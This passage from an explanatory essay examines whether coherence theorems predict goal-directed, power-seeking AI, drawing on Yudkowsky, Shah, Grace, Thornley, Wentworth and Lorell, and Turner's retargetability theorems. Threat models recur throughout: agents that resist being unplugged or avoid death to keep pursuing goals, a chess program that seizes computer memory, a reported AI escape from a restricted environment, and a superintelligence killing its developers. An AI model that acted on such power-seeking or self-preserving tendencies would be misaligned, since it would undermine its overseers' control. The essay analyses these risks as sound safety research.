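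The fruit trades are the usual argument for transitivity. For independence, Yudkowsky adapts an experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (1A) to a 90 percent chance of $5 million (1B), but most prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50 percent chance of $1 million (2A). No utility function allows both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first requires *u*($1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × *u*($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

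The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss added in front, where heads means getting nothing. So Yudkowsky imagines a switch, initially set to A, that decides which gamble the person plays if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the person is choosing between 2A and 2B and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is then between 1A and 1B, and the person pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Leaving the switch alone would have saved both pennies.

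This pump also works only on someone who lacks foresight. Someone who expects to move the switch back after tails has no reason to pay the first penny. They avoid the loss, but because they can't trust themselves to stick to a plan, they are left with 2A when they would have preferred 2B.

### Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent is told the probabilities, but an agent in the real world usually has to judge them. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this case in 1954. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) summarizes his system as a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. If an agent's preferences between acts obey Savage's postulates, they determine a probability for every event as well as a utility function. For instance, an agent that would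 rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads must think rain is more than 50 percent likely.

Savage motivated two of the postulates with the informal *sure-thing principle*, which says that if you would prefer one act to another whether you learned that an event will happen or that it won't, you should prefer that act without knowing which. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) prove in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that each of the two postulates is equivalent to a dominance condition. This brings Savage's theorem closer to the idea of avoiding dominated strategies, although here the agent's preferences determine which act is better, rather than the amount of money or goods the agent ends up with.

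Yudkowsky says that "the real argument" is a different result, the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which is about rules for acting on evidence. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2015) states it for finite sets of possible worlds and actions. The agent knows how bad each action would be in each world (its loss) and how likely each observation is in each world, but it doesn't know which world it is in. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. The theorem says that a rule is admissible exactly when it minimizes expected loss for some *prior* (an initial assignment of probabilities to the worlds) that gives every world a probability above zero.

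For example, suppose three rules for acting on a weather forecast have these expected losses:

| Rule | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 4 |
| Carefree | 4 | 1 |
| Middling | 3 | 3 |

Neither the cautious rule nor the carefree rule dominates the middling one. But an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them expects to lose 2.5 in either kind of weather, which is less than the 3 it would lose with the middling rule. The middling rule also isn't best under any prior. The cautious rule has a lower expected loss than the carefree rule if rain is more than 50 percent likely, and a higher one if rain is less likely than that. The better of the two never loses more than 2.5 on average.

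The theorems therefore differ in what they assume. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from known probabilities and derive utilities. Wald starts from known losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, and derives probabilities. Savage derives both, but needs richer assumptions about the agent's preferences. Wald's theorem is the closest to what Yudkowsky wants, because it is directly about dominated strategies. But it assumes that the agent has a utility function, so it can't show that the agent has one.

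### From theorem to forecast

None of these theorems is about AI, so forecasting AI behavior from them requires a further premise about what capable agents will do. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) before rejecting it. The argument is that agents that don't act like expected utility maximizers are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue such strategies, so they will act like expected utility maximizers.

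The usual defense of the second premise is that people shouldn't expect to notice failures of coherence in a superintelligent agent, because the agent could notice them too. Shah explains this defense in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, but disputes what follows from it.

Yudkowsky states this idea most fully in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. An agent with limited computing power can't be perfectly coherent. Suppose someone asks it how likely a mathematical claim is, and then how likely it is that the claim and a helpful lemma are both true. Thinking about the lemma may show the agent how to prove the claim, so its second answer may be higher than its first, even though two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. Yudkowsky therefore predicts only that people won't be able to identify large violations of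 coherence in advance. If a violation is simple enough for people to predict, it will also be "computationally possible for the agent to eliminate in advance", and if it is big enough for people to care about, it will do the agent enough harm to be worth eliminating.

This makes the claim relative to the observer. The threshold is the point at which an agent is better than its observers at finding its own mistakes that leave it worse off, rather than a fixed level of intelligence or perfect rationality. The same agent could look coherent to a casual user and incoherent to a research team with a large computer. It could also be full of inconsistencies that no human can find. Yudkowsky accepts this and notes that if a machine goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, people won't see the circles either.

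The comparison also depends on the agent being able to see whatever its observers can, which may not be true of an AI system that people can copy and restart. A researcher can put the same choice to a thousand copies of a language model in different words and compare the answers, but a copy that sees only its own conversation can't. The researcher may therefore find an inconsistency without being smarter than the model. Yudkowsky could reply that developers will train away such inconsistencies if they hurt performance, but then the prediction depends on what training penalizes as well as on how intelligent the agent is.

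Arbital's argument relies mostly on this kind of pressure. It retells an example of Omohundro's in which someone with circular preferences about which of three cities to be in spends $150 on taxis and ends up where they started. This behavior could be corrected without anyone knowing a coherence theorem. The traveler might notice the waste and change, or, if the traveler is an AI, its programmers might fix the problem or reinforcement learning might favor less wasteful behavior.

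It is unclear how strong this pressure is. An AI Impacts page, written mainly by its researcher Katja Grace, argues that the threat of loss will change an agent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is big enough to matter, the agent responds by becoming more coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. A developer or other outside party could also make the change. Experts sometimes tolerate a known flaw, as they do in statistics. Rougier reports that maximum likelihood, a method of estimating unknown quantities, is inadmissible in one standard setting under a common measure of error. Charles Stein caused consternation by producing a rule that dominates it, but statisticians still use maximum likelihood more than any other method.

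Yudkowsky also lists exceptions. A form of training might produce a very capable agent but leave one type of incoherence uncorrected, although the agent's own efforts to improve itself would then have to leave it uncorrected as well. An inconsistency might not make the agent any worse off. There might be a better way to make decisions that nobody has discovered. And developers might get a powerful system by running known algorithms with enormous computing power while preventing it from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky concludes that the coherence of advanced agents should not be a "load bearing premise" of a plan for developing AI safely. So he expects highly optimized agents to be coherent by default, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence guarantees coherence.

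### A toy coherence theorem

Some critics object that nobody will offer an AI a money pump, and others that any behavior maximizes some utility function. John Wentworth and David Lorell answer both objections with a small theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). The theorem assumes a deterministic MDP, in which each action leads to exactly one next state. The agent sees the whole state and acts until a fixed final time, and only the final state has value.

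Suppose an agent can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and from either door it can go to room A or room B, where its journey ends. Under one policy, the agent goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door. If this policy is optimal, A must be at least as good as B, since the agent could have gone to B from the front door. B must also be at least as good as A, since the agent could have gone to A from the side door. The policy can therefore be optimal only if the agent values the two rooms equally.

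In longer problems, the value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it:

*V*(*S*, *t*) = the maximum of *V*(*S*′, *t* + 1) over all states *S*′ that the agent can reach from *S* in one step.

If at some time a policy chooses *A* over *B* from one state and *B* over *A* from another, then *A* and *B* must have equal value, and so must the final states that the policy goes on to reach from them. These equalities can form chains. If one reversal makes final states *X* and *Y* equal and another makes *Y* and *Z* equal, then all three are equal. By the theorem, if such chains connect every final state, the policy is optimal only for an agent indifferent between all of them. Otherwise, it is optimal for some set of values that aren't all the same. A policy can therefore have some reversals and still count as pursuing some outcomes over others.

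The proof doesn't involve trades, money or an opponent, which answers the objection about money pumps. Wentworth and Lorell answer the other objection by saying that coherence is about utility over something in particular, in this case the final state. If rewards are allowed at every step, any policy is optimal for some reward function, because the rewards can favor whatever the policy does.

A commenter on the post showed that the result depends on what counts as a final state. If the state includes a record of the door the agent used, then reaching room A by the front door and reaching it by the side door are different outcomes. The policy that looked inconsistent is then optimal for an agent that values "A by the front door" and "B by the side door". Another commenter pointed out that the theorem is also trivial when the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths lead to the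 same state, and the reply was "Technically correct." The commenter considered this mostly an irrelevant technicality in the real world, where, as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same endpoint.

The building example also shows why incoherence can be hard to observe. If someone watches the agent enter only once, they see it use one door, and whichever room it chooses, the choice is consistent with simply wanting to be in that room. To find the reversal, they would also need to know what the agent would have done at the other door.

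The post's most useful point for real AI systems may be that the result doesn't require an exactly optimal agent. Suppose a policy always reaches a final state whose value is within ε of the best one available, wherever it starts. A reversal between *A* and *B* then means that the final states the policy reaches from them differ in value by at most ε. The constraint weakens along a chain of reversals, so after ten linked reversals the final states at the two ends can differ by as much as 10ε. But the theorem still applies to imperfect agents, so it doesn't imply a capability threshold at perfection.

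Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. Random transitions would be easy to add. But the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state, as in nearly every real task, because the value of an earlier state isn't well defined for an agent that doesn't know which state it is in. The theorem also doesn't derive probabilities, which a full coherence theorem would, and its agent has no memory apart from the state.

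They expect that in more realistic settings, coherence will still constrain an agent mainly when it acts now for the sake of results much later. A system that cares mostly about its next few steps can look incoherent about the distant future without losing anything it wants. If a chatbot cared only about giving a good answer to the current message, it could favor one long-term outcome today and the opposite one tomorrow without making a mistake by its own standards. One commenter therefore preferred to say that the dangerous systems are those with preferences about the distant future, and then to argue about whether people are likely to build them.

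## The argument that coherence alone does not predict power-seeking

Rohin Shah accepts that a superintelligent agent would probably look to people like an expected utility maximizer, but argues that this is no reason to expect it to seek power, because every agent fits that description, including agents that never seek power. Shah thinks the danger comes from goal-directed behavior, which aims at particular outcomes in the world, and that no coherence theorem shows that an intelligent agent must behave that way.

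### A utility function for every policy

Shah's 2018 post on the subject relies on a short construction. Take any policy, and let *h* stand for the whole history so far, including the agent's own actions. Then define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step. No agent can get more than that, so the policy maximizes expected utility.

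One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches, and in the comments Shah settled on a version with a random number generator connected to its motors. A utility function that gives 1 to every twitch the generator might pick, and 0 to everything else, makes this robot a perfect expected utility maximizer. The robot isn't trying to do anything, so it has no reason to resist when someone unplugs it. A robot whose goal was to twitch as much as possible could look exactly the same until someone tried to unplug it, but it would have a reason to resist, because it could twitch more if it kept its power supply. Shah agrees that a superintelligent version of that robot would be a threat.

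A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that it needs a correction if the agent's life can end. Suppose the policy earns 1 point per twitch, and the battery dies after three steps, for a total of 3. An agent that spent one of those steps recharging, and so lasted for ten, would miss one point but finish with 9, so the twitching policy would not be optimal. The correction is to give the agent 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy. Without it, the function unintentionally rewards survival, as the cleaning robot's reward function did.

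Another of Shah's examples is an agent that always picks the option labeled "A". A swindler could put that label on worse and worse deals, but the agent doesn't care about the deals, so by its own standards it loses nothing.

Shah argues that these agents could in principle be intelligent, though they hardly seem so. A machine might contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about many different outcomes, without any of this affecting what it does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine. But then the reason to expect goal-directed AI comes from what people want to build rather than from the mathematics.

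Shah regards the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten possible outcomes make 45 pairs, so a full record of which outcome an agent picks from each pair has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers, one for each outcome, determine its choice between any two lotteries. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are, so an agent that ranks human extinction highest can satisfy the axioms just as well as one that ranks it lowest.

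Shah also asks what the theorem would imply in a deterministic universe that an AI could predict perfectly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous in that one too. But an agent there has no use for probabilities, so the theorem implies little more than that if the agent picks *A* over *B* and *B* over *C*, it also picks *A* over *C*. It is hard to see how an AI takeover could follow from that.

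### World states and whole histories

The construction works because the utility function can depend on the whole history. Yudkowsky's examples rely on simpler outcomes, such as having a certain fruit and a certain amount of money. By that measure, an agent that trades in a circle ends up worse off, with the apple it started with and three cents less. But if outcomes are whole histories, "an apple after three swaps" differs from "an apple all along", and an agent could like it enough to pay three cents for it.

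People have preferences like this too. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them. Philosophers call this way of dividing up outcomes fine individuation, and some have objected that it threatens to make the axioms trivial.

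The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies whether the outcomes are momentary states of the world or complete histories. If they are states, coherence rules out some behavior, as in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about final states. But a utility function over states can't express everything an agent might care about, such as whether it kept a promise. A utility function over histories can express all of these preferences, but then coherence rules out no behavior.

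One commenter on Shah's post proposed considering only utility functions over states that contain no record of the agent's actions. Shah answered that one first needs a reason to think an AI system will have such preferences. Shah thinks there are such reasons, for example that people will probably want AI systems that achieve goals. But anyone who accepts a reason like that already expects goal-directed behavior, so the coherence theorem adds little to the argument.

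The twitching robot is not a counterexample to the theorems about resources and optimal policies, because they assume more than coherence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares require that extra resources make some better result possible, and more resources would not improve the robot's result. Turner's theorems are about most reward functions, and Turner acknowledged in the comments on Shah's post that twitching is optimal for some reward functions, but said that most are not like this.

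Shah's distinction also affects the common worry that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to good histories and 0 to all others, except that by mistake it gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. An agent that maximized this function would at worst cause a stubbed toe. The worry makes more sense if the error is in a simple, high-level goal. Shah does expect an agent with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

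Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined the dispute between Shah and Yudkowsky in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but that the issue was more complex than Shah had presented it. Shah's post has also figured in a wider debate about how to align AI with what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites it among discussions of whether "preferentism" is justified. Preferentism is a set of views that includes modeling human preferences as a utility function for AI to optimize.

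### Replies that start from goals

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Shah's post and agreed that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behavior, but doubted that Yudkowsky ever meant to say they did. Kosoy reads Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it. Shah thinks it doesn't matter much who made the mistake, because readers of Yudkowsky's essays end up believing that the theorems imply goal-directed behavior.

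Kosoy thought that even the conditional claim "doesn't buy us much", since without further restrictions it is empty in the way Shah describes. Kosoy concluded that researchers should look for a better mathematical setting for studying goals. But Kosoy did not want them to give up on goal-directed AI, because protecting the world from dangerous AI systems would take long, sophisticated plans, and making such plans is almost by definition goal-directed.

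Shah replied that a system can plan without being goal-directed. Google Maps plans routes and people follow them, but it has no tendency to acquire resources. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works within a model that people gave it, while a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world, and that any sufficiently sophisticated model would imply that things like resources are useful. This is a good reason to think an advanced planner would know that power is useful. But knowing this is different from acting on it, which is the gap Thorstad describes between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit.

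Ronny Fernandez wanted a definition of goal-directedness that would include the maximizers that worry people but exclude the twitching robot. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a system seems goal-directed to you if you can best predict it by modeling it as an expected utility maximizer. A chess program fits this definition. You could predict its next move by working through its code on paper, but you would usually do better to ask what you would play if you were trying to win.

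The twitching robot does not count as goal-directed under this definition, because a computer program that predicts its behavior only has to print "twitch" over and over. A program that modeled the whole world and picked the action with the highest utility under Shah's function would be much longer and no more accurate. The definition also explains why goal-directed systems might seek power. If the best way to predict a system is to imagine having its goal, you will predict that it tries to get more computing power and avoid being switched off, because you would do the same in its place.

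Shah answered that the definition includes too much. Many people without technical expertise best predict what their laptops will do by imagining that the laptops are pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry about laptops taking over the world. A defender of the definition replied that a mouse is goal-directed too, and that the danger depends on how powerful the optimizer in the best model is. Another commenter thought the definition would be hard to use in advance. To check whether a proposed AI system is best modeled as a maximizer, you would have to work out how it behaves, and by then you could check directly whether it would deceive people.

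### Grace's force toward goals

Katja Grace accepts that any behavior is consistent with maximizing some utility function, but argues that this shows only what is logically possible, while forecasts are about what is likely. Even if coherence rules out no behavior, it could still make some kinds of behavior much more common than others.

Grace also argues that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. Two couples might be sitting in parked cars, the first because they enjoy it and the second because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple is likely to drive off once they resolve their disagreement. An agent's preferences can conflict similarly, which gives it a reason to change even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done so far.

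In Grace's more realistic example, a hypothetical Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. Assistant-Bot may have wanted exactly this series of purchases, or may just like to agree with salespeople. But if it prefers better memberships and more money for its user, and weighs these preferences differently from one offer to the next, its own preference for money gives it a reason to correct the inconsistency. Its behavior will change when it does.

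The pressure could also come from outside the agent, either because designers and training procedures favor systems that waste less or because coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones.

Although the twitching robot is coherent, Grace concludes that becoming more coherent generally makes an agent more goal-directed in the everyday sense. Grace expects the changes that make an agent more coherent to be small. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on something like twelve. It is unlikely to develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades, or to take up twitching. An agent that stops working against itself also has more effect on the world. For example, a company that keeps replacing its chief executive might expand into textiles one week and close everything outside its core business the next. It would get further under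 a single executive with either plan. The AI Impacts page on coherence arguments likewise separates what coherence logically requires from what is likely to accompany it.

Grace doesn't know how strong this force is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices of the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. The force also doesn't affect some preferences. An agent that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't incoherent if it cares what day it is, but its owner might still want to correct it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have saved $2 by buying the first one.

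In the comments, Shah told Grace that they had been talking about different steps in the argument. Shah thought the coherence argument worked if an agent cares about things and what it cares about is reasonably simple, but denied that an agent must care about anything just because it is superintelligent. Shah thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, which answers questions from stored knowledge and rules, would not care about anything, and found it "at best questionable" whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did.

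Grace suggested separating agents that weakly have goals, which have some drive toward something at least some of the time, from agents that strongly have goals, which pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence would push an agent from weak goals toward strong ones. Shah agreed that this argument makes sense, and said the weaker step is from intelligence to having weak goals at all. Grace and Shah also agreed that this push probably doesn't act on an agent with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is on an agent with a few. It might be substantial as soon as an agent has any goals, or only when the agent is already close to being a consistent maximizer. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, thought the title of Shah's post had caused some of the confusion, because "imply" often means "make likely" in ordinary speech. Bensinger suggested "entail" instead, and the title now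 uses that word.

Ngo was not satisfied with Grace's reply, because it relies on preferences inside the agent without explaining what they are. A footnote does say what counts as a preference, but it refers to the agent's behavior across a range of circumstances, so Ngo thought Shah's original objection still applied. Ngo compared expected utility to the "health points" of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points in certain games, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it's unclear what it would mean for a real person to have 40 health points, and theorems about the game don't make it clearer.

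Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, replied that such theorems could still be a great advance. If they showed that the best way for a doctor to choose among patients was to give each a number of points and subtract a similar number for similar injuries, he argued, that would teach us a lot about medicine even if nobody could define "damage". Ngo agreed that this would help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but not someone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolism. Ngo thinks that people who want to understand an AI system's goals should likewise study its concepts and desires and the role these play in its thinking, and that talk of utilities distracts from this.

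Ngo's criticism makes Grace's argument harder to apply to a language model, since it isn't obvious which of the model's internal features, if any, are preferences. The criticism matters less when the pressure to become coherent comes from outside. A developer who sees Assistant-Bot waste $1 a week can retrain it without a theory of its preferences, though the developer might fix only that one mistake. Another commenter made a similar point about agents that correct themselves. If becoming fully coherent takes a lot of effort, an agent may find it easier to adopt a simple trick that blocks a particular money pump and leave its other preferences as they are.

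### Incomplete preferences

Shah grants that coherent agents maximize expected utility and asks what follows. In a 2023 essay, Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He argues that none of the theorems cited for this claim supports it, and he describes a trick that blocks every money pump of one kind.

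Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are not about dominated strategies, and Wald's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Defenders of coherence therefore need a separate argument for completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options.

Completeness requires that an agent facing two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that there is a third possibility, a *preferential gap*, so having to pick an option doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete. He distinguishes a gap from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer one if you add a dollar to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost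 wedding album may still have none if you add a dollar to the egg, because they can't compare the two well enough for a dollar to make a difference.

Let *A* be the egg, *A*+ the egg with an extra dollar, and *B* the album. The agent prefers *A*+ to *A*, but has no preference between *B* and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give *B* the same utility as both *A* and *A*+ while giving *A*+ a higher utility than *A*.

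This agent can follow a dominated strategy. Suppose it starts with *A*+ and someone offers it *B* in exchange. It has no preference between the two, so it might accept, and it might then swap *B* for *A* for the same reason. It would end up with *A* when it could have kept *A*+. This can happen even if the agent knew about both offers from the start.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a rule under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up *A*+ for *B*, the agent refuses *A* and keeps *B*. Its preferences are still incomplete. If it had started with *B* and never turned down *A*+, it could swap *B* for *A*.

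Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent choose something it likes less, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down *X* and then has to choose between *Y* and *Z*. Because it can see ahead, it would have turned down *X* only if at least one of *Y* and *Z* was no worse than *X*. The rule could force a bad choice only by forbidding *Y*, because *Y* is worse than *X*, and leaving *Z*, which is worse than *Y*. But then *Z* would also be worse than *X* by transitivity, so the agent would never have turned *X* down.

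If Thornley is right, the problem also affects the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 2022, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Critics mostly objected to Thornley's title, which says that there are no coherence theorems. One preferred a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that an agent must be coherent in some way to avoid some kind of self-defeating behavior. Thornley replied that on any such definition, either there are no coherence theorems or they can't establish what the argument for AI risk requires.

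Shah answered with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap between two possible worlds, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to accept. If nobody can take money from the agent by leading it through a cycle of swaps, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap. Shah said this too, and added that nobody should expect a plain-English summary of a theorem to list all its assumptions. By the end, they agreed about what the theorems prove and disagreed mainly about whether other people had been making a serious mistake.

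An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids dominated strategies without being an expected utility maximizer over outcomes like eggs and albums. Some readers thought that describing the outcomes in more detail would preserve the original claim. The agent treats *B* differently depending on what it has already turned down, and Shah's construction supplies a utility function over whole histories that fits this behavior. But the twitching robot also maximizes a utility function of this kind. As one commenter replied, using utility functions over histories removes nearly all the predictive content that Yudkowsky wanted from the theorems.

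However, incomplete preferences don't make an agent safe. An agent that can't choose between the egg and the album may still prefer each of them with an extra dollar to the same item without it. If so, it has some reason to gather dollars. Thornley's argument removes one reason to expect advanced AI systems to be expected utility maximizers, but agents that aren't expected utility maximizers can still find money useful.

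### A separate premise about outcomes

The dispute restarted in 2026 when a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, wrote under Shah's post that Shah's objection "entirely failed to track what the original argument was about". The commenter argues that strategies that go in circles score worse in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes, and that evolution likewise selected against such strategies in living things, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. On this view, an AI could in principle have an infinitely strong preference for a history full of circular trades, but training would "crush out" that preference. As evidence, the commenter cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which, according to the comment, AI systems were coherent enough to hack their way out of a restricted environment.

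Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply. The second is that, if so, a highly competent agent will show dangerous instrumental convergence. The commenter took Shah's point to be that the second part doesn't work without the first. For example, an agent might want to reject all planning and act at random from moment to moment, and getting better at satisfying that desire would not make it seek power.

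The reply accepts that training can supply the first part. Developers already reward models for outcomes, especially in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Its author strongly expects powerful future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but says that no theorem guarantees this and that this leaves an important opportunity for people trying to make AI safe.

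The two comments are therefore closer than they sound, since both give training as a reason to expect agents that care about outcomes. The first treats this as part of the coherence argument, and the second treats it as a premise that needs a separate defense. The second is more accurate, because coherence theorems are not about what training rewards. If someone instead defined coherence as effectively bringing about future outcomes, goal-directedness would follow from it, but the argument would be partly circular, as another commenter under Shah's post observed.

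Stating the premise separately also makes it easier to see how it could fail. Training that grades only outcomes gives an agent little reason to care about anything else, but developers can grade actions too. The blog post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* describes an agent that copies a profit-seeking trading program's legal trades and makes no trade when the program would break the law. This agent maximizes a utility function and can be nearly as profitable as the original, but it won't commit a crime to make money. The post's other example is the chess program, which chooses only among legal moves.

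Restricting an agent's actions doesn't always restrict their effects. In the comments on Shah's post, one reader explained how a program that can only search for chess moves might still gain resources. If its search uses up the computer's memory, the operating system may shut down other programs to free some. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training could reinforce its heavy memory use, even though it has no information about other programs. The example is hypothetical, but it doesn't require the program to have any preferences about the world outside chess.

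*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* expects developers to want agents that respect limits, since an unrestricted maximizer with access to a company's systems could do a lot of damage even if it were no smarter than a person. The main drawback is that such agents are harder to train. A trading firm knows its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could train one agent purely for profit and then train a second to imitate it except where it breaks the rules, though this would take two training runs instead of one. The post acknowledges that this won't help if the first agent is superintelligent and kills its developers before they can train the second.

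## The argument that power-seeking tendencies do not require optimal agents

Even an AI system that cares about outcomes will pursue them imperfectly, and the theorems about optimal policies don't cover imperfect agents. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory to the policies that real systems learn. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) began this work by showing that very little of the argument depends on optimality. The proof swaps the rewards of different outcomes and relies on the agent's choice changing to match. Many agents that are far from optimal also change their choices when the rewards change, a property Turner and Tadepalli call *retargetability*.

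### Imperfect ways of choosing

Turner and Tadepalli return to Pac-Man and simplify it to three outcomes. Either the ghost catches the player now, or the player survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders. An agent that maximizes utility therefore walks into the ghost in those two cases and avoids it in the other four.

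Other ways of choosing lead to similar results. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to *e*^(*u*/*T*), where *u* is the outcome's utility and *T* is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. A *satisficer* picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold. An agent might also draw two outcomes at random and keep the better one, or deliberately pick the worst outcome. The table gives the chance that each of these agents dies.

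| Agent | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimizer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational, *T* = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| Better of two random draws | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The probability of death averages one third in every row, because each agent treats death the same as an apple with the same utility. The minimizer ranks outcomes in the opposite order from the maximizer, and it still survives in four of the six cases. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive.

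### The definition and the theorem

To state the general result, let *f*(*X* | *θ*) be the probability that a decision procedure with parameter setting *θ* picks an outcome from the set *X*. The parameter might be a utility function or the reward function developers use in training. Let Θ be the set of settings under consideration. As with reward functions, the orbit of a setting contains the versions of it that shuffling can produce, but here it includes only those in Θ.

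Let *A* be one set of outcomes, such as dying now, and *B* another, such as the two fruits. The procedure is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if, for every orbit, there are *n* shuffles with the following properties. Take any setting in the orbit that makes *A* more likely than *B*:

- each of the *n* shuffles turns it into a setting that makes *B* more likely than *A*;
- each of the new settings is still in Θ;
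- two different shuffles never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different old ones.

According to the main theorem, if a procedure is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B*, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many settings favor *B* as favor *A*. The proof matches each setting that favors *A* with *n* partners that favor *B*, one for each shuffle. These partners are all different, because a single shuffle never turns two different settings into the same one, and the third condition prevents two shuffles from producing the same partner. *B* is therefore at least as likely as *A* in at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the settings. In the Pac-Man example *n* is 2, because the agent's utility for death can swap places with its utility for either fruit.

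The 2021 paper showed only that at least as many reward functions favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. It suggested that having many more options would make the tendency stronger, and the new theorem proves this. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

The parameter doesn't have to be a goal. One of the paper's examples is a rule whose parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. The rule picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the result to survival, so the theorem applies even though the rule has no goal. A rule that always picks death is not retargetable, because changing its parameter makes no difference. The theorem therefore counts settings without explaining why any of them leads to survival. Its implications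 for a real system depend on whether the settings people use are typical of the whole orbit.

For agents that do have utilities, Turner and Tadepalli prove a result that covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. All the agents in the table choose this way. If *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, and the relabelings that produce these copies leave the full set of options unchanged, then at least *n* times as many versions of each utility function favor *B* as favor *A*.

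Some agents that researchers have proposed as safer than maximizers also have power-seeking tendencies. A *quantilizer*, for example, ranks its options by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent, so that it doesn't push for the most extreme option. Turner and Tadepalli's proof covers quantilizers that start out treating all options as equally likely. They conjecture that it extends to others if every option in *B* starts out at least as likely as every option in *A*. A quantilizer that starts from what people normally do might not meet this condition, because people rarely seize power even when they could.

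### A thousand lasting outcomes

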